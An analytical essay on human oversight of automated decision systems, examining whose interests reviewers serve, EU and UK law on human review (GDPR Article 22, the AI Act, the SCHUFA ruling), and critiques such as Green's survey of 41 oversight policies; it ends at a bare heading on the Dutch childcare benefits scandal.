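# Whose interests a human overseer of an AI system protects

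## Who a human overseer works for

Human oversight of AI means assigning a person to monitor, check or overrule the output of an automated system. Benefits agencies assign people to check software that looks for fraud, social media companies to check software that removes posts, and employers to check software that ranks job applicants or manages drivers. The person assigned is called a human overseer, or a reviewer if they check individual cases. When a law, court order or official policy requires the check, it is called mandated human review. The usual justification for oversight is that it protects people, since a machine may wrong someone and a person should be there to notice. How well it protects them depends largely on whose interests the overseer looks after.

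When a city photographs parked cars and lets software issue fines from the pictures, the city is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and the company that sold it the software is the provider. The clerk who checks the photographs before the fines go out is the overseer. The motorist who is fined is the affected person, though she did not choose the software and does not employ the clerk. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019), a law review article on real and apparent human involvement in automated decisions, describes a triangle made up of the automated system, the "human in the loop" (the common name for someone who takes part in a system's individual decisions) and the affected party. The triangle leaves out the deployer, who bought the system and hired the human, and whose interests may differ from the affected party's.

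Sometimes the clerk can serve both the city and the person fined by catching a mistake. If the software misreads a number plate, the fine goes to a stranger in another town, who complains. The city spends staff time on the complaint, refunds the money and never collects from the driver who was really there. But suppose the software reads the plate correctly, and the driver had stopped because a passenger had collapsed, which excuses her under the city's rules. She pays the 40 euros because contesting the fine would take her an afternoon, so the city gains money from the error.

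Both drivers are false positives, people wrongly flagged. A false negative is a case the system should have flagged but didn't, such as an illegally parked car it misses, and here only the city loses. Oversight for the deployer means checking for the deployer's own losses, whether in money, fraud, legal liability or reputation. Oversight for affected people means checking for wrongs done to the people judged, whether or not the deployer also loses. A clerk who oversees for the city looks for misread plates and missed offenders, while one who oversees for motorists also looks for circumstances like the collapsed passenger.

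Researchers who define oversight tend not to address this difference. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a given task, inside organisations that also have economic requirements to meet. They measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They list safety, health and fundamental rights among its goals, with operational efficiency as a possible secondary goal. The designers of each oversight arrangement must still decide whose harms count and how much mitigation is sufficient.

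### Five questions about a reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer is effective only if she has enough causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit her role. They are chiefly concerned with risks to fundamental rights. But a fraud checker whose role is to save the agency money would also meet all four conditions if she could open every file, reopen any case and concentrate all day, and sincerely wanted to save that money. Finding out whose interests an overseer protects therefore also requires looking at the arrangement she works under.

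1. Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the reviewer? Employment by the deployer does not settle the matter, since judges draw salaries from the state and rule against it, but the state cannot easily dismiss them. Ordinary staff have less protection. At the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, followed up an experiment on human resources and banking professionals with interviews and workshops. The participants saw their role as representing their employer's perspective, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. There were only 13 of them, all volunteers. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, a long study by three American law professors, expect the same of reviewers steeped in a company's culture: adding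 one is very unlikely to alter the outcomes the company prefers.

2. Who can start a review, and which cases reach it? A deployer that picks the cases will tend to pick those where it expects to lose money. If the affected person can start a review, she must first know that there was a decision and how to contest it. This is hardest under risk selection, where officials use a score only to choose whom to investigate, because the person may never learn that a score existed. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions do not cover this. A reviewer can satisfy every one of them and do nothing for a case that never arrives.

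3. What can the reviewer see? The parking clerk has a photograph of a car, and the collapsed passenger is not in it. Crootof and colleagues give a medical case: software estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion, and the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows this can correct the estimate. A reviewer who sees only the data that the software used has little chance of finding out what the software missed.

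4. By whose losses do managers judge the reviewer's work? They may count cases closed per hour, or money recovered, or wrongful decisions found. The count matters even if nobody gives the reviewer an instruction. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, and the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes operators who decline to override a system, meaning to depart from its output, because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right.

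5. Does a disagreement stop the harm in time? In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Timing matters as much as authority. If an agency stops a benefit in March and a reviewer restores it in September, the claimant has still missed six months' rent.

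If the answer to the last question is bad enough, the review is nominal, or rubber-stamping, which means a person is present but has no real chance of changing the outcome. Crootof and colleagues, following Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, give the example of a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who can answer complaints only with "that's all the computer will let me do." The other questions still matter when the reviewer has real power, because she can use it on the deployer's behalf.

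### What a careful check is worth, and to whom

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency uses software to flag claimants for suspected fraud, and 70% of the people it flags are innocent. A careful check costs the agency 60 euros per case and identifies 80% of the innocent people. A wrongful accusation costs the person 5,000 euros. It costs the agency 50 euros on average, because only 1 in 20 wrongly accused people appeals and each appeal costs the agency 1,000 euros.

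One check prevents 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 wrongful accusations. That is worth 0.56 × 5,000 = 2,800 euros to the people accused but only 0.56 × 50 = 28 euros to the agency, which pays 60 euros for the check. An agency that minimises its own costs therefore skips the check, even if nobody there is careless or malicious.

Worse software does not change the agency's answer. If every person flagged were innocent, a check would save the agency 40 euros, which is still less than it costs. Counting both sides' losses together, the check is worth its 60 euros as soon as about 1.5% of the people flagged are innocent. What does change the agency's answer is the appeal rate. If *a* is the share of wrongly accused people who appeal, the check pays for the agency when

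0.56 × *a* × 1,000 > 60,

that is, when more than about 10.7% appeal.

| Wrongly accused people who appeal | Saved for the agency per check | Agency's result after paying 60 euros | Saved for the people accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.60 euros | −54.40 euros | 2,800 euros |
| 5% | 28 euros | −32 euros | 2,800 euros |
| 10.7% | 60 euros | about 0 | 2,800 euros |
| 20% | 112 euros | +52 euros | 2,800 euros |

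Compensation would have a similar effect. With 5% appealing, the check would break even if the agency had to pay about 1,143 euros on top of its costs in each of those appeals. The agency can also make appeals harder, which cuts its appeal costs and makes careful checking worth even less to it. The calculation leaves out guilty people whom the reviewer would clear by mistake, and including them would make the check still less attractive to the agency. It also leaves out scandal. If newspapers report the wrongful accusations, each one may cost the agency far more than 50 euros, which would bring its interests closer to those of the people it accuses.

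An appeal rate of 5% is, if anything, high for American health insurance. Members of plans sold on the marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act (ACA) appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2024, according to figures from the health policy organisation KFF reported in Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024*. Insurers upheld their decision in 66% of those appeals. People also rarely appeal refusals of prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before treatment, but they succeed more often when they do: about 67% of the time in Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans, and 43% in plans on the federal marketplace, according to MedCity News (2026), which also draws on KFF. These are not error rates for all denials, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and the insurers' trade group attributes most denied claims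 to faulty paperwork, duplicates and services the plan does not cover. Software did not make all these decisions, either. Still, very few people appeal even where appeals often succeed, so an organisation that learns of its errors only through appeals will hear about a small part of them.

### Nine reasons to put a human in the loop

Deployers and lawmakers have other reasons for wanting a human present, some of which have little to do with catching errors. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a rule might give to the human in the loop. They do not sort the roles by who benefits, but most serve different parties depending on how the deployer sets up the job.

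The most familiar role for a human overseer is to correct the system. The human may fix factual mistakes, fit a general rule to an unusual case, or counteract bias. Crootof and colleagues warn about Michigan's unemployment fraud system, which for a time accused people without any human check. Whether correction helps affected people depends on which errors the reviewer looks for. It is also uncertain how well people correct machines. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and adding a human tended to make results worse where the AI was better than the human. But this result concerns overall performance. A reviewer could spare many innocent people and still lower a fraud system's overall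 accuracy by also clearing some guilty ones.

In a resilience role, the human takes over when the system breaks down, as a pilot does when the autopilot fails. Here the airline, the passengers and the pilot all want the same thing. In a friction role, the human is there to slow the system down. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could require human approval of individual trades to restrain high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell faster than people can follow. Friction slows the deployer and may give an affected person time to object, but the delay harms someone waiting for a first benefit payment.

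Two of the overseer's roles seem to exist for the person affected by the decision. The justificatory role is to give reasons, which the person can use to accept the decision or to fight it. The dignitary role rests on the view that a decision by machine alone treats a person as an object. In the strong form of this view, a human decision-maker is more respectful simply by being human. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker form more palatable, in which the human decision-maker matters because they listen, consider the individual case and let the affected person answer back. Either role can end up serving the deployer. A reviewer who does not understand why the system reached its result can only make up reasons afterwards. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman in which people found decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. A deployer therefore benefits from having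 a human visibly involved, whatever that human does. This is legitimation, which means making a system more acceptable to the public, courts or regulators, whether or not it has become safer.

A human in an accountability role answers for the result. If the reviewer had the power, information and time to decide, this is fair and gives the affected person somebody to hold responsible. If she did not, she is what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", who takes blame that belongs elsewhere. A human in a stand-in role serves as proof that somebody has acted on the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently play this role. It gives both the deployer and the regulator evidence of diligence. In *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, the legal scholar Koulu warns that oversight in EU policy could become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies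 automation and fails to protect fundamental rights.

"Warm body" roles exist to preserve jobs, so they serve the overseer's own interests. Doctors, lawyers and fighter pilots have all argued for keeping humans in charge of the work they do. They may be right, but Crootof and colleagues point out that professionals often present the wish to keep a job as a concern about errors, and that protecting a doctor's job is bad for patients if the doctor injures more of them than the system would. In an interface role, the human helps people deal with the system, as a tax adviser does when entering a client's figures into specialised software. The client gets help with the software, and the deployer saves the cost of making it easy enough for clients to use themselves.

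Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role they intend the reviewer to play, or to make designers state it. The reviewer's powers would then depend on that role. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions needs insight into the system but no power over it, and a liability sponge only needs to be present. Crootof and colleagues concede that designers will be "loath to admit" to wanting a sponge. An outsider will usually have to infer the role from the reviewer's powers.

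### Deferring to the machine and taking the blame for it

A reviewer with every power she needs may still accept the system's output with less scrutiny than the evidence calls for. This tendency is called automation bias. She relies on the output instead of looking for information herself. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced ones. Complexity increases the bias, because people who feel unqualified to question a calculation tend to accept it.

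A reviewer should usually agree with a system that is usually right, so frequent agreement does not prove automation bias. In their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in professionals who overrode recommendations to suit their own preferences. Automation bias also does not explain the worked example, where the agency skips the check because of its cost, before any reviewer could be biased. Training reviewers and showing them how confident the system is, as the EDPS recommends, may reduce automation bias, but neither measure gives the agency a reason to spend 60 euros to save 28.

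When the system fails in public, the overseer can also be useful to the deployer by taking the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) studied who is blamed after accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the system and the people who designed, bought or managed it.

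Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to infer its level from a tank that stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also ignored problems with clogged filters for weeks. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo it was driving had its own safety features, which switched off whenever Uber's software was in control. The local police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. Some evidence suggested that the driver had been looking at a screen. Elish argues that operators in such cases get more blame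 than their share of control justifies, though she does not claim that they are blameless.

It is less clear how far the idea applies to a benefits office. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and she expects moral crumple zones to form in the first days after a highly publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software, and the technicians escaped blame. Wrongful benefit decisions also come to light slowly, so a reviewer may be less likely to become a scapegoat. The milder version seems more relevant, in which a deployer answers a complaint by pointing out that a staff member approved the decision. Gaube and colleagues call it an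 illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

### Oversight as a management tool and as a selling point

Human oversight is popular with lawmakers and companies even though it often disappoints. The legal scholar Goldenfein offered an explanation in the 2026 paper *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making). He argues that rules requiring oversight work as a "managerial instrument" that organisations use to balance regulatory compliance, efficiency and the distribution of liability. How they do so depends on which of three legal forms the rule gives the human's role: final decision-maker, system operator or "supply chain input". Each form puts the overseer in a different relation to the organisation that controls the automation and distributes responsibility differently.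 An official who signs a benefit decision would be a final decision-maker, and a safety driver would be a system operator. The third label suggests labour that a company buys like any other component, which would place the reviewer furthest from whoever decides what the system is for.

Goldenfein starts from the premise that studies consistently find that human oversight does not improve system performance. Sterz and colleagues call the results mixed and point to cases where operators did catch a system's errors. Goldenfein's main argument still holds with this correction, because a rule can help managers and still protect people. A company that needs a reviewer's signature to comply with the law will employ reviewers, and whether they do any good then depends on what the company must legally prove about them.

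Wilson and colleagues criticise the way organisations advertise oversight, comparing "humanwashing" to greenwashing, the practice of making a product look kinder to the environment than it is. Companies and commentators say that a system has a human in the loop to make it look good, but don't say what the human can do. Wilson and colleagues object partly to the word "loop". In remote control of a robot, information travels from the sensors to a person, and the person's commands travel back to the machine. A system that decides on loans or benefits has no such return path by default, so the reviewer may be "in the loop" only in the sense of being kept informed. Vagueness can also bring a legal advantage, since some protections under European data protection law apply only to decisions made solely by automated means. They quote Ben Green, a critic of oversight policies, who argues that such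 policies legitimise flawed government algorithms.

They propose a test for any system said to have a human in the loop. The first question is whether the human helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions. If the human takes part in decisions, the next questions are what effect the human is supposed to have and whether there is any evidence of it. If there is no evident effect, the claim is probably humanwashing. The test should expose nominal review well enough, provided the deployer publishes something to check, but it would not expose oversight that works for the wrong party. A reviewer whose job is to find extra fraud suspects among people the software has cleared would pass, because she has an obvious effect on decisions.

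## What laws on human review require, and for whom

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, and the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, both provide for human review and are fairly explicit that it should protect the people a system judges. Both also let the organisation doing the judging choose the reviewer.

### The GDPR's right to a human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects. Refusing someone a loan would normally be significant enough, unlike recommending a film.

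Article 22 allows an organisation to decide by machine alone in three exceptional cases: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list human intervention among them. This matters for benefits agencies, which usually act under a statute.

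Article 22 also specifies that the intervention is "on the part of the controller", so the controller supplies the human. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, usually the deployer. When a bank customer asks for a human, for example, the bank chooses that person.

The word "solely" causes a further problem, because both the ban and the right to intervention depend on it. Suppose a lender's software refuses loan applications and a clerk clicks "confirm" on each refusal. If the click counts as human involvement, Article 22 no longer applies, and an applicant cannot use it to demand the human intervention she could have demanded if the software had decided alone. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, warns that such rules may encourage organisations to add superficial oversight. He also points out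 that a right to intervention after the decision leaves it to people who have already been harmed to ask for help, and many of them lack the means or knowledge to do so.

### SCHUFA and scores that others follow

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled against one way of avoiding Article 22. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained its method in general terms, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a business secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

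The Court ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant would then have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA, which calculated the score, could give.

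The judges looked at what the bank's involvement changed, not at whether a bank employee was formally present, which makes nominal review a weaker defence. But they did not say how closely a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling also places the duties on the score's provider, so any human intervention would come from SCHUFA, which has an interest in defending its scores. The case was about contracts. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority gave advice on the separate question of whether Article 22 also covers risk selection by public authorities.

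### The AI Act's overseer

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and managing workers, deciding on public benefits and judging creditworthiness. Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so the oversight is meant to protect the people the systems affect. If the software misses a fraudster, a benefits agency loses money, but no one's fundamental rights are threatened.

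Article 14 is mostly about design, so it falls largely on the provider. The provider must build the system so that an overseer can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It expressly leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources for oversight, and it does not require the overseer to be independent.

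The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, often an employee, whose duties may conflict with the organisation's interests. The organisation may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 26 of the AI Act gives a reviewer similar protection, so a benefits agency could appoint a well-trained reviewer with full authority to reverse decisions and then judge her by how much money she recovers.

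Article 86 lets a person ask a deployer to explain a significant decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, if she believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be based solely on the system's output, so the right still applies when a clerk has clicked "confirm". Article 86 does not require the deployer to reconsider the decision.

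| Provision | Whose protection it is for | Who acts | What the affected person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person the decision is about | The controller | Human intervention and a chance to contest, if the decision was solely automated and rests on contract or consent |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People whose health, safety or rights are at risk | Mainly the provider, through design | Nothing directly |
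| AI Act, Article 26 | The same people | The deployer, which picks the overseer | To know that a listed high-risk system is in use |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person the decision is about | The deployer | An explanation |

The GDPR lets people complain to data protection authorities and go to court, and the AI Act lets them complain to market surveillance authorities.

### The law in December 2026

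The AI Act's oversight duties do not yet apply. In June 2026, members of the European Parliament approved simplification measures for companies, including later deadlines (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). These deadlines have been in force since July, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The timing for Article 86 is less clear. It is in a separate section on remedies, but the right it gives depends on a system counting as high-risk, so people may find it hard to use before the other rules apply. For platform workers, the Platform Work Directive adds rules on human review, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026.

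Article 22 of the GDPR remains in force unchanged, but this may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would have recast Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make fully automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention a mere formality. EDRi also objected to a plan to let organisations refuse or charge for some of people's requests to see their own data, because such requests help to uncover discrimination.

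National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted part of this. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, kept Article 22 as a ban with limited exceptions. The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, also kept the right but made the contract exception easier to use, by letting an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The governments agreed their position on 21 October. The journalist Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, and negotiations between the two will follow.

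If the June wording became law, more lenders could refuse applicants automatically and offer human review only afterwards. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention, but they would have to ask for it, and the American insurance figures suggest that few would.

Britain has already made a larger change. It kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health data. They must tell people about such decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as solely automated unless there is "meaningful human involvement", and ministers may specify what that means. Legally, then, a British lender cannot avoid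 the safeguards by having a clerk click "confirm". But because it may now automate most decisions, it also has less reason to involve a person before refusing a loan.

### What regulators count as meaningful review

European regulators asked for meaningful involvement well before the British Parliament wrote the phrase into law. Green quotes 2018 guidance in which the EU's data protection authorities required more than "a token gesture", and guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a person only rubber-stamps it. Both bodies also warned that decisions may still count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often.

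How often a reviewer agrees with the software is, by itself, a poor test of how carefully they check its decisions. Suppose software gets 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and two reviewers each override 50. One overrides exactly the 50 wrong decisions and leaves no errors. The other picks 50 at random. On average, she corrects 2.5 errors and reverses 47.5 correct decisions, which raises the number of errors from 50 to 95. Both reviewers agree with the software 95% of the time. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that Spanish police also agreed 95% of the time with VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. To find out whether the officers were checking carefully, an auditor would have to look at the cases they changed and a sample of those they left unchanged.

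The Dutch data protection authority takes a broader approach in its guidance of July 2025. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a government notice on the guidance, explains that human intervention should serve a practical purpose and help prevent unintentional exclusion or discrimination. The authority offers organisations examples and questions on five factors: people, technology, design, process and governance. Considering these factors is more useful than relying on an agreement rate, because a capable reviewer may still fail if the process leaves her no time. But the deployer is responsible for arranging all five, and is also the first to judge whether it has arranged them well.

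In a September 2025 paper, the EDPS proposed judging human oversight by its results. It calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible good effect, such as preventing harm or making decisions fairer. A reviewer who reads every file without improving the decisions is therefore not providing meaningful oversight. If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to presume that the system is deciding by itself. The EDPS does not offer the paper as a legal interpretation, so a deployer that fails the test has not necessarily broken the law.

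The EDPS also adopts Sterz and colleagues' condition that overseers need intentions that fit their role, and specifies that these include considering the interests of the people affected. A fraud checker who cares only about the agency's money would not meet this condition. The EDPS recognises that employers shape these intentions through deadlines, costs and profit targets, and gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. Software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and flagged differences as possible debts. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but managers set targets that rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees passed notices on without proper review.

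In Poland's employment service, managers interfered more openly. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they also had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines for overrides. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

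To deal with such problems, the EDPS recommends regular external audits and ways for affected people to appeal and report errors. It also presents six principles from the legal scholar Laux, who wants institutions to assume that overseers may be biased or self-interested. Organisations would rotate people in oversight roles, involve several people in decisions and publish tests of how well the oversight works. Affected people could challenge the oversight in court. These measures would reduce the deployer's influence over the reviewer more than training would, but the EDPS warns that they may still fail if the organisation's own norms are biased.

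### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green doubts that better rules for reviewers can solve the problem. He collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 are proposed or enacted laws, eight are guidance documents and ten are about risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child protection. He sorted them by the principle each one emphasises.

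| Principle | Policies | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A nominal reviewer is enough to avoid the rule |
| Preserve human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive requiring a human to make final decisions in high-impact federal cases | People tend to use their discretion badly |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | The policies do not define "meaningful", and what they suggest it involves either does not help or is very hard to achieve |

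He found the documents through literature, news stories and searches, so the numbers describe only his collection, not all the world's laws. Ten of the 14 documents on discretion concern the American risk assessment tools, which were already controversial. Still, the collection shows how often lawmakers had relied on the weakest version. All 20 policies on "solely" automated decisions are laws or bills.

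His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Government algorithms make errors, treat some groups worse than others and apply fixed rules to people whose circumstances differ.
2. Lawmakers respond by allowing such algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
3. People cannot reliably do what this condition asks of them.
4. The errors, the bias and the rigidity therefore remain.
5. The condition still reassures lawmakers, courts and the public, and it shifts blame from the leaders who chose the algorithm to the staff who operate it.
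6. Oversight requirements therefore help flawed algorithms into use without making them safe.

### Can people do the job?

Green presents a good deal of evidence that people often cannot provide the oversight these laws require. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from risk assessments, frequently to detain people the tool had recommended for release. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust the output more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

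An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff, and then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes. Green thinks spotting these mistakes is harder than making the predictions.

The evidence shows that reviewers perform poorly on average, but review can still help in some cases. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-protection staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. He also cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. He says that how far better design could improve oversight is an open empirical question. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms effectively is therefore too strong if it covers every possible arrangement, but it is reasonable as a default. Green uses it as a default when he asks agencies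 to prove that their own form of oversight works.

A reviewer might also do more than predict. An experiment in which participants see the same facts as the algorithm can test whether they predict better than it does, but not what happens when a motorist explains that her passenger had collapsed. Green can reply that people who see a risk score tend to give more weight to risk and less to everything else. That weakens the case for showing the reviewer the score at the start, but the motorist's explanation still has some value.

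When judges detain people whom an algorithm would have released, their discretion harms the people it was supposed to protect. A law could let reviewers override software only in the affected person's favour, so that a benefits reviewer could clear a claimant but not add a new suspect. Even a poor reviewer could not then leave the claimant worse off than the software had. The deployer would bear the losses from false negatives, but in criminal justice they might fall on future victims, so the rule suits benefits and parking fines better than bail.

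More recent evidence supports Green's pessimism but suggests a different cause. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, which the EDPS also describes, some of the 1,400 professionals received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that feature, and some received none. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests before fairness, even when the company had only implied those interests. These reviewers may have been able to notice unfairness. If loyalty stopped them from acting on it, training them to detect errors would not help much, and who appoints and rewards them would matter more.

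### Does the requirement legitimise bad systems?

The claim that oversight requirements help flawed algorithms get adopted needs evidence beyond proof that reviewers fail. Even if every reviewer failed, their presence might have reassured nobody, or agencies might have bought the same software without the requirements.

Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court knew of concerns about the score's accuracy and bias and relied on judges' discretion to address them. It also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because there is no reason to use the score if it may not change any sentence, and if it may, the court's reassurance no longer holds. The court explicitly linked oversight to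 approval by giving judges' discretion as a reason for allowing the tool.

His other examples show officials using oversight to defend a system. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, described it as merely a "second opinion" that staff would review. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the technology was wrong 96% of the time. These statements show what officials hoped the public would accept, but not that the public accepted it or that the systems would have been dropped if no human had been involved.

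To test properly whether oversight rules make automation more acceptable, researchers could compare how readily similar agencies adopt algorithms with and without such a rule, or ask people to judge the same flawed system with and without a reviewer. Martin and Waldman found that people see decisions as less legitimate the more AI is involved, which makes the claim plausible but does not show how many systems were adopted because of an oversight rule. If a human would otherwise decide alone, a rule that provides only weak review may do harm by making automation acceptable. But abolishing the rule would not help the people affected if the same software would then be used without a reviewer.

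Green goes further and argues that even perfect oversight would legitimise unjust systems. A reviewer who caught every false match would make police facial recognition more accurate, and so harder to oppose for people who consider it unacceptable surveillance. That may be right, but it is an objection to the surveillance, not to the oversight. Someone who thinks a benefits agency may legitimately look for fraud has no reason to object when its reviewers get better at clearing innocent people.

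### Justification and approval before adoption

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it for high-stakes decisions, rather than rely on reviewers. An agency would first write a report on whether the decision should involve the algorithm at all. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, humans should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most or all of the work. In mixed cases, humans should decide by default and use the algorithm only where research shows that it helps them.

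An agency that wants human oversight would also have to show that it works. Green suggests testing it first on laypeople in a laboratory, then on the staff who would do the job, and monitoring it after adoption. The agency would publish its report, and the public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve it before the agency could use the algorithm. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. The EDPS now also recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, in addition to human oversight.

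The proposal avoids much of the reviewer's conflict of loyalty, because the decisive check happens before an employee has to contradict her employer. It also makes the agency's leaders answer for their choice. Whether it protects affected people depends on who approves the system. Benefit claimants are a minority in most places, and a council whose voters want a crackdown on fraud might approve a system that wrongly accuses many claimants. The proposal is for government agencies, so private employers and platforms would need a different version.

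Article 27 of the AI Act contains a milder form of the idea. It requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe their plans for human oversight. They must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but they do not need its approval or the public's. The EU has postponed this duty too.

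## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

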